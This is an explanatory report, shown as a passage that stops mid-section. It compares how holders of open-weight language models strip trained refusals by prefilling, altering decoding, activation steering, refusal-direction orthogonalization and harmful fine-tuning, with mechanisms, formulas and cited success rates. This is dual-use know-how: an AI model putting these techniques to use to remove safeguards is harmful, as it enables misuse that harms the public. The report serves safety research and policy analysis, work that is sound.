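# Inference-time attacks and fine-tuning compared as ways of removing safeguards from open-weight AI models

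## The safeguards in a released model and what its holder can change

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and let customers use them over the internet. Others publish the files so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. Researchers call these published models, such as Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, open-weight. Their developers seldom release the training data and code as well, so "open-weight" is usually a more accurate label than "open source".

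Developers train most open-weight chat models to refuse harmful requests, and *safeguards* here means that trained refusal. A person who holds the model's files can try to undo it while the model is generating text, which is called an inference-time attack, or by changing the files themselves, most often through further training, called fine-tuning. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged these safeguards easier to remove than those of closed models.

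### How a model turns a request into text

Software first cuts the request into tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The model takes the tokens so far and calculates, for each token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability goes to "Paris". A rule outside the model then picks one token. The rule may always take the most probable token, or it may draw one at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

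The model generates each token from all the text so far, including the part of the answer already written, and the calculation includes no record of who wrote which token. In chat models, a template puts special markers around the user's message. Training has made the model continue the text after the last marker as an assistant would, but it still generates the answer in the same way as any other continuation.

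The weights determine the probabilities. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, describes them as numerical values that a model learns during training and that determine its output for a given input. There are billions of them, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion in the 13 chat models studied in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). Weights stay the same from one request to the next, and they are what a person downloads.

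Activations are the intermediate results that the model computes for one particular text and does not keep afterwards. The most important of them form the residual stream. Each token starts out as a long list of numbers, often several thousand, and this list passes through dozens of layers. Every layer reads the list, works out something to contribute and adds it to the list. If x is the list for one token as it enters a layer, the layer does two additions:

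- y = x + attention, where attention brings in information from the earlier tokens;
- new x = y + MLP(y), where the MLP (a small neural network inside the layer) works on that token alone.

After the last layer, the model converts the running total into the probabilities for the next token.

A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable properties of the text, such as its language or sentiment. Arditi and colleagues found one that corresponds to refusing, called the refusal direction. When they erased it from the residual stream, the chat models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

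### What refusal training changes

Development starts with pre-training, in which the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights until it predicts the text well. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has most of the finished product's knowledge, but it only continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions.

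Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers, or has people compare answers and rewards the model for the kind they prefer. The model learns to refuse in the same way, from examples of harmful requests answered with polite refusals or from pairs in which the refusal ranks above the compliant answer. This training adjusts the model's weights somewhat and adds no separate refusal module.

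Researchers can measure how much safety training changes a model by giving the base model and the trained model the same text and comparing their next-token probabilities at each position. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that the probabilities usually differ mostly over the first few tokens of the answer, where a refusal would begin, and much less after that. The paper calls this "shallow safety alignment". In another of its tests, making a model without safety training more likely to open with the stock words of a refusal raised its safety scores to roughly those of a properly trained model. Standard safety tests can therefore give a good score to a model that has learned little more than how to start a refusal.

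*ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defences, still treats the concentration of the difference in the opening tokens as normal for current models, and identifies it as the weakness that prefilling and changes to the token-picking rule exploit. It also reports a training method that spreads the difference over more of the answer. Shallowness therefore seems to result from the usual training methods and is probably not inherent to refusal training.

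Measurements of model internals also suggest that refusal occupies a small part of the network and that the model's knowledge survives post-training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) collects several such measurements. One group traced the safety behaviour of Llama models to 50 attention heads (components of the attention step), and another attributed over 90% of the causal effect on safety to as few as 5% of neurons. A third found that post-training moves the refusal direction but leaves the model's representations of knowledge in place. These results come from particular models, mostly instruction-tuned ones.

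### Why filters and monitoring do not travel with the file

A company that offers a commercial chat service may run filters, separate from the model, that check each request and answer and block harmful ones. It can also monitor accounts for signs of misuse and close them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish such external measures from safeguards "baked into the model parameters", and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes much the same distinction between model-based defences and scaffolding around the model.

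Only safeguards built into the model remain after a download. A filter is a separate program, which runs on a private computer only if the owner starts it. Account monitoring doesn't work because running a downloaded model requires no account. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes external safeguards as trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model, and adds that nobody can centrally monitor the use of open-weight models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA, in a joint paper for companies, warned that open-weight models often arrive as bare files and that safeguards run by the provider are "no longer universally enforceable".

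The developer also loses the ability to correct a mistake in copies that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an April update made the hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering and it began to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

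The UK AI Security Institute still sees value in shipping a filter with an open-weight model, both as protection against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse and for developers who build products on the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can run filters and monitor accounts as the maker of a closed model does, and its customers never hold the weights. Someone who does hold the weights can remove the safeguards.

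### What the holder controls, and a test for sorting attacks

With a hosted model, a user controls the request and perhaps a few options. The holder of an open-weight model controls the whole process.

The holder's own software assembles the input and picks the tokens, so the holder can write the first words of the model's answer for it to continue (prefilling) or change the rule for picking tokens (decoding manipulation). The holder can also leave out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. For this reason, Arditi and colleagues tested their attack both with and without a system prompt.

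While the model runs, the holder can read the residual stream and alter it by adding or removing a direction at chosen layers. This is called activation steering, and it has many harmless uses, such as controlling sentiment or truthfulness. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that using it as an attack generally requires direct access to the inference process or the model's hidden states. Customers of a hosted service normally don't have either kind of access.

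The holder can change the model's weights and save the result as a new model. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Weight orthogonalization, popularly called "abliteration", uses a single calculation to stop the weights from writing along the refusal direction.

Cleverly worded requests, the ordinary "jailbreaks", stand apart from all of these, because customers of closed services can try them too.

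The attacks available to a holder are easiest to sort by whether they change the stored weights. If someone copies the model files to another computer and runs them with ordinary software, only changes to the weights carry over.

| Route | What the holder changes | Needs training | Stored in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | The opening of the answer | No | No |
| Decoding manipulation | The rule for picking tokens | No | No |
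| Activation steering | The residual stream during the run | No | No |
| Weight orthogonalization | The weights, by direct calculation | No | Yes |
| Harmful fine-tuning | The weights, by further training | Yes | Yes |

Researchers disagree on how to classify weight orthogonalization. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) groups abliteration with prefilling as "inference-time attacks", although its method section describes abliteration as a permanent edit to the weight matrices. Neither attack uses gradient-based training, the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which models learn. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for such attacks, lists the removal of refusal directions among attacks on internal representations, separately from fine-tuning.

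Inference-time attacks and changes to the weights are easy to confuse because the same attack can take either form. Arditi and colleagues showed that erasing the refusal direction from the activations during every run is mathematically equivalent to editing the weights so that they never produce it, and the model gives the same answers either way. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) treats the two as one method for measurement but assigns them to different threat models, classing the first as a modification of the running software and the second as a persistent change to the weights.

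For risk and policy, whether an attack changes the weights matters more than whether it involves training, so orthogonalization counts here as a weight change. Someone who edits the weights does the work once, and everyone who later runs that copy gets the effects, including people who do not know it was altered. Steering activations requires modified software for every run, both for the attacker and for anyone else who wants the same effect. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to verify by cryptographic signature that a model file matches the one its developer published. This check would detect an orthogonalized or fine-tuned copy but not an inference-time attack, which leaves the developer's file unchanged.

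A few methods fall near the boundary between weight changes and inference-time changes. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and save the learned changes in a small add-on file, called an adapter, which the software combines with the model. An adapter counts as a weight change because it consists of trained parameters distributed as a file. A saved steering vector is also a small file, but it counts as an inference-time change because it has no effect unless the recipient's software modifies the model's activations at every run.

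### Removing refusal and adding capability

Casper and colleagues write that holders can tamper with a model to "remove safeguards or add harmful capabilities". Removing refusal gives access to what the model already learned in pre-training, while adding a capability means teaching it something new. Fine-tuning can do both in a single run, but inference-time attacks and orthogonalization can only remove refusal.

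How much a malicious user gains from removing safeguards alone depends on the knowledge already in the model. Kuo and colleagues argue that adversaries who fine-tune are often only removing refusal, since pre-trained models contain much harmful knowledge. They tested this on models with defences designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning, and got harmful answers without any training.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI trained the model with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats, and in a coding environment on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in breaking into systems. The fine-tuned model still fell short of OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level for biology.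 This result is reassuring about gpt-oss, but it does not carry over to the stronger open-weight models released since.

Some developers now limit a model's capabilities before release, because they cannot protect its refusals afterwards. Moonshot AI removed cyber-related material from two phases of training for its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, a version without these measures scored 90.5% and the released model 81.0%, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Bypassing the model's refusals does not recover the difference, which would take further training. But the released model keeps the capability reflected in its 81.0% score, and refusal training does not lastingly prevent people from using it. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms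 scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent also reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model, and that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen without weights.

Filtering training data seems to work for whole technical fields, such as biology with dangerous applications, though results vary with the implementation. Casper and colleagues find that it does not build durable protection when the target is a simple tendency, such as refusing harmful requests.

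Some developers publish the base model alongside the chat version. A base model never received refusal training, so it has no refusal safeguards to remove, but getting harmful text from it can be difficult because it continues documents and does not reliably follow instructions. Publishing it also limits what better refusal training can achieve, because the holder can start from the base model instead. Kuo and colleagues use "Base" differently, for ordinary refusal-trained chat models without an extra defence.

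### Four criteria for comparing the routes

Reliability is the attack success rate, the share of test requests that the attacked model answers harmfully. This rate means little unless the reader knows which judge scored the answers and how many attempts the attacker had. Output quality is how accurate, coherent and useful the answers remain once the refusals are gone. Reach across requests is whether the attacker can do the work once for all later requests or must repeat it for each one. Ease of sharing depends on how much skill and special software a second person needs to benefit from the first attacker's work.

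## Attacks that change only how the model is run

Prefilling and decoding manipulation both depend on the shallowness of refusal training, while activation steering acts on the model's internal state.

### Why prefilling works

Write x for the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the answer. At step t the model calculates

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is the probability of each possible next token, given the request and all the answer tokens so far. In a prefill attack the attacker writes the first k answer tokens, the model starts at token k+1, and the formula stays the same.

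The probability of a complete harmful answer is a product of two factors:

P(harmful answer | x) = P(compliant opening | x) × P(the rest | x, compliant opening).

Refusal training can make this product very small by shrinking only the first factor. Suppose that training cuts the chance of a compliant opening to 0.1%, but that a model which has opened that way still completes the answer 90% of the time. In ordinary use it then gives a harmful answer less than once in a thousand attempts. A prefill supplies the opening, so the first factor drops out and the model completes the answer 90% of the time. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

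*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* explains why ordinary training does not change the second factor. People who write example answers for training do not write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. When the developer later rewards or penalises the model's own answers, the model already opens almost every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, so there are almost no harmful openings to penalise.

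The same paper measured the effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 330 harmful requests and GPT-4 as the judge. Without an attack, the model gave almost no harmful answers. The attack success rate was 42.1% with five prefilled tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, which fits the idea that the training mainly affects the start of the answer. But the rate levelled off below 60%, so the training seems to have some effect beyond the opening.

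The researchers then trained the model on 256 extra examples in which an answer starts harmfully and switches to a refusal. After that, prefilling succeeded on only 2.8% to 4.5% of requests, depending on the length of the prefill. The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. So prefilling exploits a gap in the usual training, and developers can narrow that gap with little loss of performance on ordinary instructions, at least on this older model.

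*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reached a similar conclusion without retraining. During generation, its method penalises the tokens that the base model favours. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little loss on ordinary benchmarks.

Some ordinary jailbreaks exploit the same weakness indirectly. The attacker searches for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Someone who runs the model can skip the search and write the start of the reply themselves.

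### The 2026 prefill study

In 2023 Vega and colleagues showed that simple prefills worked on early open-weight models, but most later studies covered only a few models and a few kinds of prefill. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, tested 50 models from six providers in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026).

The researchers used 23 prefill strategies, none tailored to a particular model. They prepared five variants of each strategy for every request, giving 115 prefills per request. The main test set has 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers generated most of the prefills with a publicly available modified language model, which they chose to avoid refusals.

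Two automated judges assessed each answer without seeing the prefill. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard rated from 0 to 5 how much the answer would help someone do harm, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful or harmless. The main results count an answer as a success only if the first judge rated it at least 4 and the second labelled it harmful.

Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests on which the single most successful strategy worked with at least one of its five variants. The any-strategy rate is the share on which at least one of the 115 prefills worked, so it measures the success of an attacker willing to try them all.

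For comparison, the researchers also sent each request 115 times with no prefill, because some models will answer a harmful request if it is simply repeated. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, while Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models refused most consistently. Repeated attempts therefore explain much of a prefill attack's success on DeepSeek-R1, while its success on Kimi-K2-Thinking is due much more to the prefill.

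The main comparison covers six large models. For five of them, the best-strategy rate ranged from 74% (GLM-4.7) to over 90% (Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next), and the any-strategy rate was close to 100%. The Thinking version of Qwen3-Next was more robust, with an any-strategy rate of 75%. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

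These rates depend a good deal on the attacker's strategy. Averaged over the six models, the most successful strategy worked on 73.7% of requests, while a generic phrase of agreement worked on only 19.6%. This may partly explain why Kuo and colleagues found much smaller effects when they tried a single prefill on small models.

These rates also depend on the judges. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, the best-strategy rate was 91.1% according to one judge and 98.3% according to the other, but 55.3% when both had to agree on the same answer. The any-strategy rate stayed at 96.1% under the stricter rule. An attacker with 115 attempts can succeed even if many of them fail, so differences that are visible in the best-strategy rate may not appear in the any-strategy rate.

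#### Reasoning models

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before their final answer, and an attacker can prefill either part. In most of the reasoning models that Struppek and colleagues tested, the harmful content appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and a refusal often followed in the final answer. They still counted these cases as successes, because they read a selection and found the content well organised, often as steps or working code. This seems the right choice for open-weight models, since a person running the model on their own computer can read the reasoning. Judging only the final answers would give much lower success rates.

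OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mostly resisted prefills in its reasoning, with an any-strategy success rate of 25%. When the researchers made it skip the reasoning and prefilled the final answer, the rate rose to at least 99%. The robustness of gpt-oss therefore depends largely on its reasoning stage, which anyone running the model can skip.

The researchers also tailored prefills to particular models. On gpt-oss-120b, a tailored prefill succeeded on 92.2% of requests with the reasoning stage still in use, and it produced longer answers than the general strategies did. On the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next, a tailored prefill succeeded on 54.8% of requests, compared with 32.4% for the best general strategy. The rate rose to 83.8% when the researchers also cut the reasoning short. With this modest effort to adapt the attack, they exceeded the model's 75% any-strategy rate, which covers only general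 prefills.

#### Effects on ability, and a comparison with modified models

A prefill might also make the model worse at answering. To check, Struppek and colleagues prefilled answers to harmless questions from two standard tests, one in mathematics and one in graduate-level science. They ran these tests only on gpt-oss-120b and the two Qwen3-Next models, because the tests take a lot of computing.

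The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy on the mathematics test under most strategies. Their accuracy fell mainly under strategies that garble the text, and those rarely got harmful answers. On gpt-oss-120b, where the general strategies skip the reasoning stage, accuracy in mathematics fell by 10 to 54 percentage points from a baseline of 96.2%. The tailored prefill, which keeps the reasoning, lowered it by 4.8 points. Most of the damage seems to come from skipping the reasoning, and little from the prefilled words.

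The paper also compares prefilling with prompting copies of the same three models whose weights were edited to remove refusal. The researchers sent each request to the edited models five times, with no prefill. GPT-5.2 then compared the best answer from each method and chose the clearer, more complete and more detailed one.

| Model | Original, best general strategy | Original, any of 115 prefills | Modified copy, five plain attempts | Answer GPT-5.2 preferred |
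|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning skipped) | over 90% | at least 99% | 98.3% | Prefilled, 86.9% of cases |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | over 90% | close to 100% | 91.6% | Modified copy, 85.8% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 32.4% | 75% | 78.2% | Modified copy, 92.2% |

Struppek and colleagues conclude that the modified models roughly match prefilling by an attacker who uses every strategy. But that attacker makes 115 attempts per request, while the user of a modified model makes five, so the modified models are much more efficient. Prefilling also has an advantage in the quality comparison because it has a larger pool of answers, which makes the preference for the modified Qwen3-Next models more striking. The gpt-oss result points the other way, and the researchers call the comparison preliminary.

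The researchers also note that the requests ask for general information and need little reasoning, so prefilling could work less well on technically demanding ones. They did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, but assume most were because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. The study also predates newer open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Why changing the token-picking rule works

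Refusal training makes a compliant opening improbable, but its probability rarely falls to zero. Decoding manipulation gives such an opening more chances to appear.

Software usually lets the user set a number called the temperature, T, which changes each token's probability as follows and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T).

A higher temperature (T) flattens the distribution. Suppose a simplified model has two possible openings, a refusal with a probability of 99% and a compliant one with 1%. The software draws the compliant opening in 1% of answers at T = 1 and in about 9% at T = 2. At a temperature of zero, also called greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so the model always refuses.

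Repetition adds to the effect. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance p of a compliant opening is 1% per attempt, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one, and a hundred attempts have about a 63% chance. If p is 9%, ten attempts have about a 61% chance. After a compliant opening, the model is in the same position as after a prefill, and its remaining tendency to refuse is weak.

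The software may also discard unlikely tokens before it draws one. A common rule, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share. If a refusal opening has 99% of the probability, it is often the only one left. Top-k instead keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, however low their probabilities, so a compliant opening can still be drawn.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that changing the decoding settings was enough to get many harmful answers from the open-weight chat models of the time. They suggested that developers had fitted refusal training too closely to the default settings. In 2024, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* repeated the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack succeeded on 54.9% of one set of harmful requests and 84.3% of the set Huang and colleagues had used. After the extra training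 on answers that recover from a harmful start, the rates fell to 11.3% and 1.0%.

#### Later tests

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 128 harmful requests in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*. With each model's default settings, plain repeated sampling produced harmful answers to 3.9% of requests for Llama 2 and 91.4% for Vicuna, an early chat model with weak refusals. The rates for the six newer models were between 4.7% and 32.0%.

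Their results also support the suggestion about default settings. On Llama-3.1-8B, an automated search for harmful answers succeeded on 24% of requests under the default rule and on over 90% under a top-k rule. For 30 of the 128 requests, the search found nothing under the default settings but succeeded under every alternative they tried. The search looks for improbable answers, so the 90% figure is the share of requests for which the model could produce a harmful answer, and a user who changed the rule and sampled a few times would succeed less often.

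Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven models, most of them recent and none larger than 27 billion parameters. For each request that a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten answers from that model at a high temperature. On average, 91.9% of the sampled answers were still refusals. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused requests, depending on the model, at least one of the ten answers was coherent and did not refuse. These percentages somewhat overstate the harm, because some of the refused requests were harmless and an answer that does not refuse can still be harmless.

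On harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 43% of the high-temperature samples diverged from the usual opening within four tokens. About half of these were still refusals, only worded differently, which helps explain why temperature alone has a limited effect on each single answer.

Raising the temperature can even reduce compliance with harmful requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests through four models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, did not get the same verdict every time. Higher temperatures made the verdicts less stable, but the highest temperature had the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the answers may have become too incoherent to be useful. Verdicts were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text,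 where the model may have no clear rule to follow, while requests about self-harm almost always got the same verdict.

Attackers are more likely to get a harmful answer if they sample many answers to the same request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when it answered each once under greedy decoding. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also found more harmful answers as the number of samples grew, but the gains diminished after a moderate number.

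An attacker who makes many attempts must pick out the few useful answers, and an automated judge may not do this well. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) generated 100 answers to each of 50 requests and found that different scoring methods gave sharply different success rates for the same answers. Some methods gave high scores to incoherent text because it contained no refusal. High-temperature sampling produces more incoherent text, so success rates based on searching for refusal phrases probably exaggerate what this attack achieves.

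### Why steering works, and why its strength matters

Refusal training affects a model's internal state before the model starts to answer. Howard and colleagues used the residual stream at the last token of the request to predict, almost perfectly, whether a model would refuse under greedy decoding. Activation steering changes this internal state.

To build a steering vector, researchers run the model on pairs of texts that differ in one property, for example formal and casual versions of the same message. They record the activations at a chosen layer and average the differences, which gives a vector v that corresponds to the property. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) traces the technique to work by Turner and colleagues in 2023. While the model generates text, modified software changes the list of numbers h for each token:

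new h = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the property. The later layers then use the altered numbers.

Arditi and colleagues weakened refusal by erasing the refusal direction at run time. Other steering vectors can weaken it by accident. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors built for different purposes consistently shifted the attack success rate and partly overlapped with the refusal direction. It also cites work arguing that refusal depends on several directions. If that is right, a single vector may remove refusal less completely in some models than in others.

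Steering does not depend on how a response begins, because the software can apply it at every token. Training a model to recover from a harmful start is therefore less clearly a defence against steering than against prefilling.

The main difficulty is choosing the steering strength, α. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used 313 harmful requests to test vectors meant to make Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B behave harmfully. At a strength of 1, all 313 answers were coherent, but only one was harmful. At 3, only 63 answers were coherent, and at 5 only 4 were. A user has to find a strength between these extremes that makes answers harmful but keeps them coherent, if one exists. The paper warns that its results do not establish a best strength for models in general.

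The likely reason is that the later layers were trained on activations in a certain range. A small push keeps the activations within that range, while a large one produces combinations that did not occur in training. Erasing a direction avoids part of this problem because it only reduces the activations' component along that direction to zero.

Other studies of added vectors found similar drawbacks. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with plain instructions across five kinds of behaviour. Steering brought out general dispositions, including harmful ones, about as well as instructions did, but it was worse where the behaviour required knowledge. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with instructions. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that text can become incoherent before standard tests of knowledge and fluency show any decline.

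Evaluations of steering as a safety measure often ignore coherence. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* cites an evaluation on 17 safety datasets that never checked whether the steered text was coherent. A steering attack's success rate therefore means little unless coherence was also measured.

### Control over the software

The effects of all three methods end with the run, and using them requires control of at least the relevant part of the software that runs the model.

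Some hosted services give customers part of that control. Struppek and colleagues note that several providers allow prefilling through their APIs, and many let customers set the temperature. The providers' filters and account monitoring still apply to these customers.

Defences that work during generation depend on the same control. Howard and colleagues' defence against high-temperature sampling first generates a few tokens greedily. If these look like the start of a refusal, it continues greedily and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards them and samples as usual. This raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% with little delay. The penalty on tokens favoured by the base model also runs during generation. As with a filter, neither defence protects a model if its holder leaves it off.

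## Attacks that change the weights

Weight orthogonalization depends on knowing how a model represents refusal, while harmful fine-tuning leaves it to training to find the change.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found one direction in each of their 13 chat models that largely controlled refusal. When they erased it from Llama-3 8B, the share of answers to harmful requests that contained a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. The share that an automated judge rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. The two measures differ because some answers contain no refusal but are still harmless. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama-3 70B offered to help and then explained that the Earth is round.

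The "refusal direction" is named for its effect, and what it represents is unclear. Arditi and colleagues suggest that it could stand for something like "harm" or "danger". In four base models, which had no refusal training, they found that harmful requests already produced activations along the direction identified in the matching chat model, while harmless requests did not. Refusal training therefore seems to connect an existing signal to refusal. If so, an attacker can stop refusals by cutting off that signal, without undoing everything that safety training did.

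### Why editing the weights works like intervening at run time

Each token's list of numbers in the residual stream is a sum of outputs from weight matrices, including the embedding matrix, which supplies its starting values. Because the model only adds to this list, an attacker can keep the refusal direction out of it either by erasing the direction after each addition or by ensuring that no addition contains it.

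Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The amount of r in a list x is r·x, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Erasing r means subtracting that amount:

new x = x − (r·x) r.

Suppose a toy model uses lists of only two numbers, and r = (0.6, 0.8). One part adds a = (2, 1) to the stream, and another adds b = (3, −1).

- The amount of r in a is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so erasing it leaves (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).
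- The amount of r in b is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1, so erasing it leaves (3, −1) − (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, −1.8).
- The two cleaned contributions add up to (3.2, −2.4).

Adding first and then erasing gives the same answer. The sum a + b is (5, 0), the amount of r in it is 3, and (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4).

Weight orthogonalization builds the cleaning into the matrices. If a matrix W turns an input u into the contribution Wu, the edited matrix is

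new W = W − r(rᵀW),

and its output for any input is Wu − (r·Wu) r, which is the old contribution with r erased. The edited matrix cannot produce an output that contains r, whatever text the model is processing.

The later layers also have to behave the same way in both versions. Suppose one copy of the model runs on special software that erases r after every addition, and another has edited matrices and runs on ordinary software. Both start with the same list, so the first layer makes the same cleaned contribution in each, and the lists still match when they reach the second layer. The same reasoning applies at every layer, so the two copies end with identical probabilities for the next token. Arditi and colleagues could therefore use their run-time results to describe the edited models as well.

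The argument depends on each matrix's output entering the stream unchanged. In some recent models, another step first rescales the output, entry by entry. In the toy example, doubling the first entry of the cleaned contribution (0.8, −0.6) gives (1.6, −0.6), whose component along r is 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 instead of zero. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found this design in four of the eight larger models he edited. Adjusting one version of the edit for the rescaling lowered the four models' refusal rates on harmful requests by 3 to 20 percentage points. Erasing the direction at run time avoids this problem because it acts on the stream after the addition, so for these models the simple weight edit only approximates the run-time attack.

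Arditi and colleagues found that an edited Llama-3 8B could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked, so the edit does not simply block the words of a refusal. When they gave the model a mixed list of requests and asked which ones it would reject, it picked out the harmful ones, as the original model had, but gave incoherent reasons. A model's account of what it would refuse is therefore poor evidence of whether someone has edited it.

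### One direction or several

Later studies found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of them. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions, which they describe as cones, that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. In their experiments, a jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still internally represented the request as harmful.

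Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, including refusals because a request is unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. But steering the model along any of these directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The researchers explain this by a core of features shared across refusals, with further features that shape the style of each kind. When they erased directions, some components of refusal remained.

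These findings matter to an attacker only if erasing one direction leaves much of the refusal in place, because a model can represent refusal along many directions and still lose most of it when one is erased. Evidence on whether it does is mixed. Young cites one group that removed more refusal by erasing several directions than by erasing one. He also cites another that could turn safety refusals up and down along a single dimension, and a study of Llama-3-8B in which one dominant direction controlled refusal while smaller ones, such as one linked to role-play, adjusted it.

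Models that reason before they answer seem harder to edit this way. They can settle on a refusal anywhere in their chain of reasoning, not only at the start of the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested this on four models with 1,946 requests, generating five chains of reasoning for each request and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed with each other much more often than answers from different chains, so the reasoning affects whether the model refuses.

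They then looked at requests where the model's reasoning determined whether it complied. In a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome, and two sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policy, the outcome emerged more gradually. Erasing a refusal direction made all four models comply with more harmful requests, but less reliably than Arditi and colleagues had found for chat models, and with a noticeable loss of general ability.

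### Whether removal is getting harder

The 2024 results came from models that are now old. The developer of a newer removal method has claimed that older models lose their refusals easily, while the latest generation resists edits that remove a direction. Young tested this claim in November 2026 on five pairs of models. Each pair had an older and a newer release from the same developer, 9 to 23 months apart.

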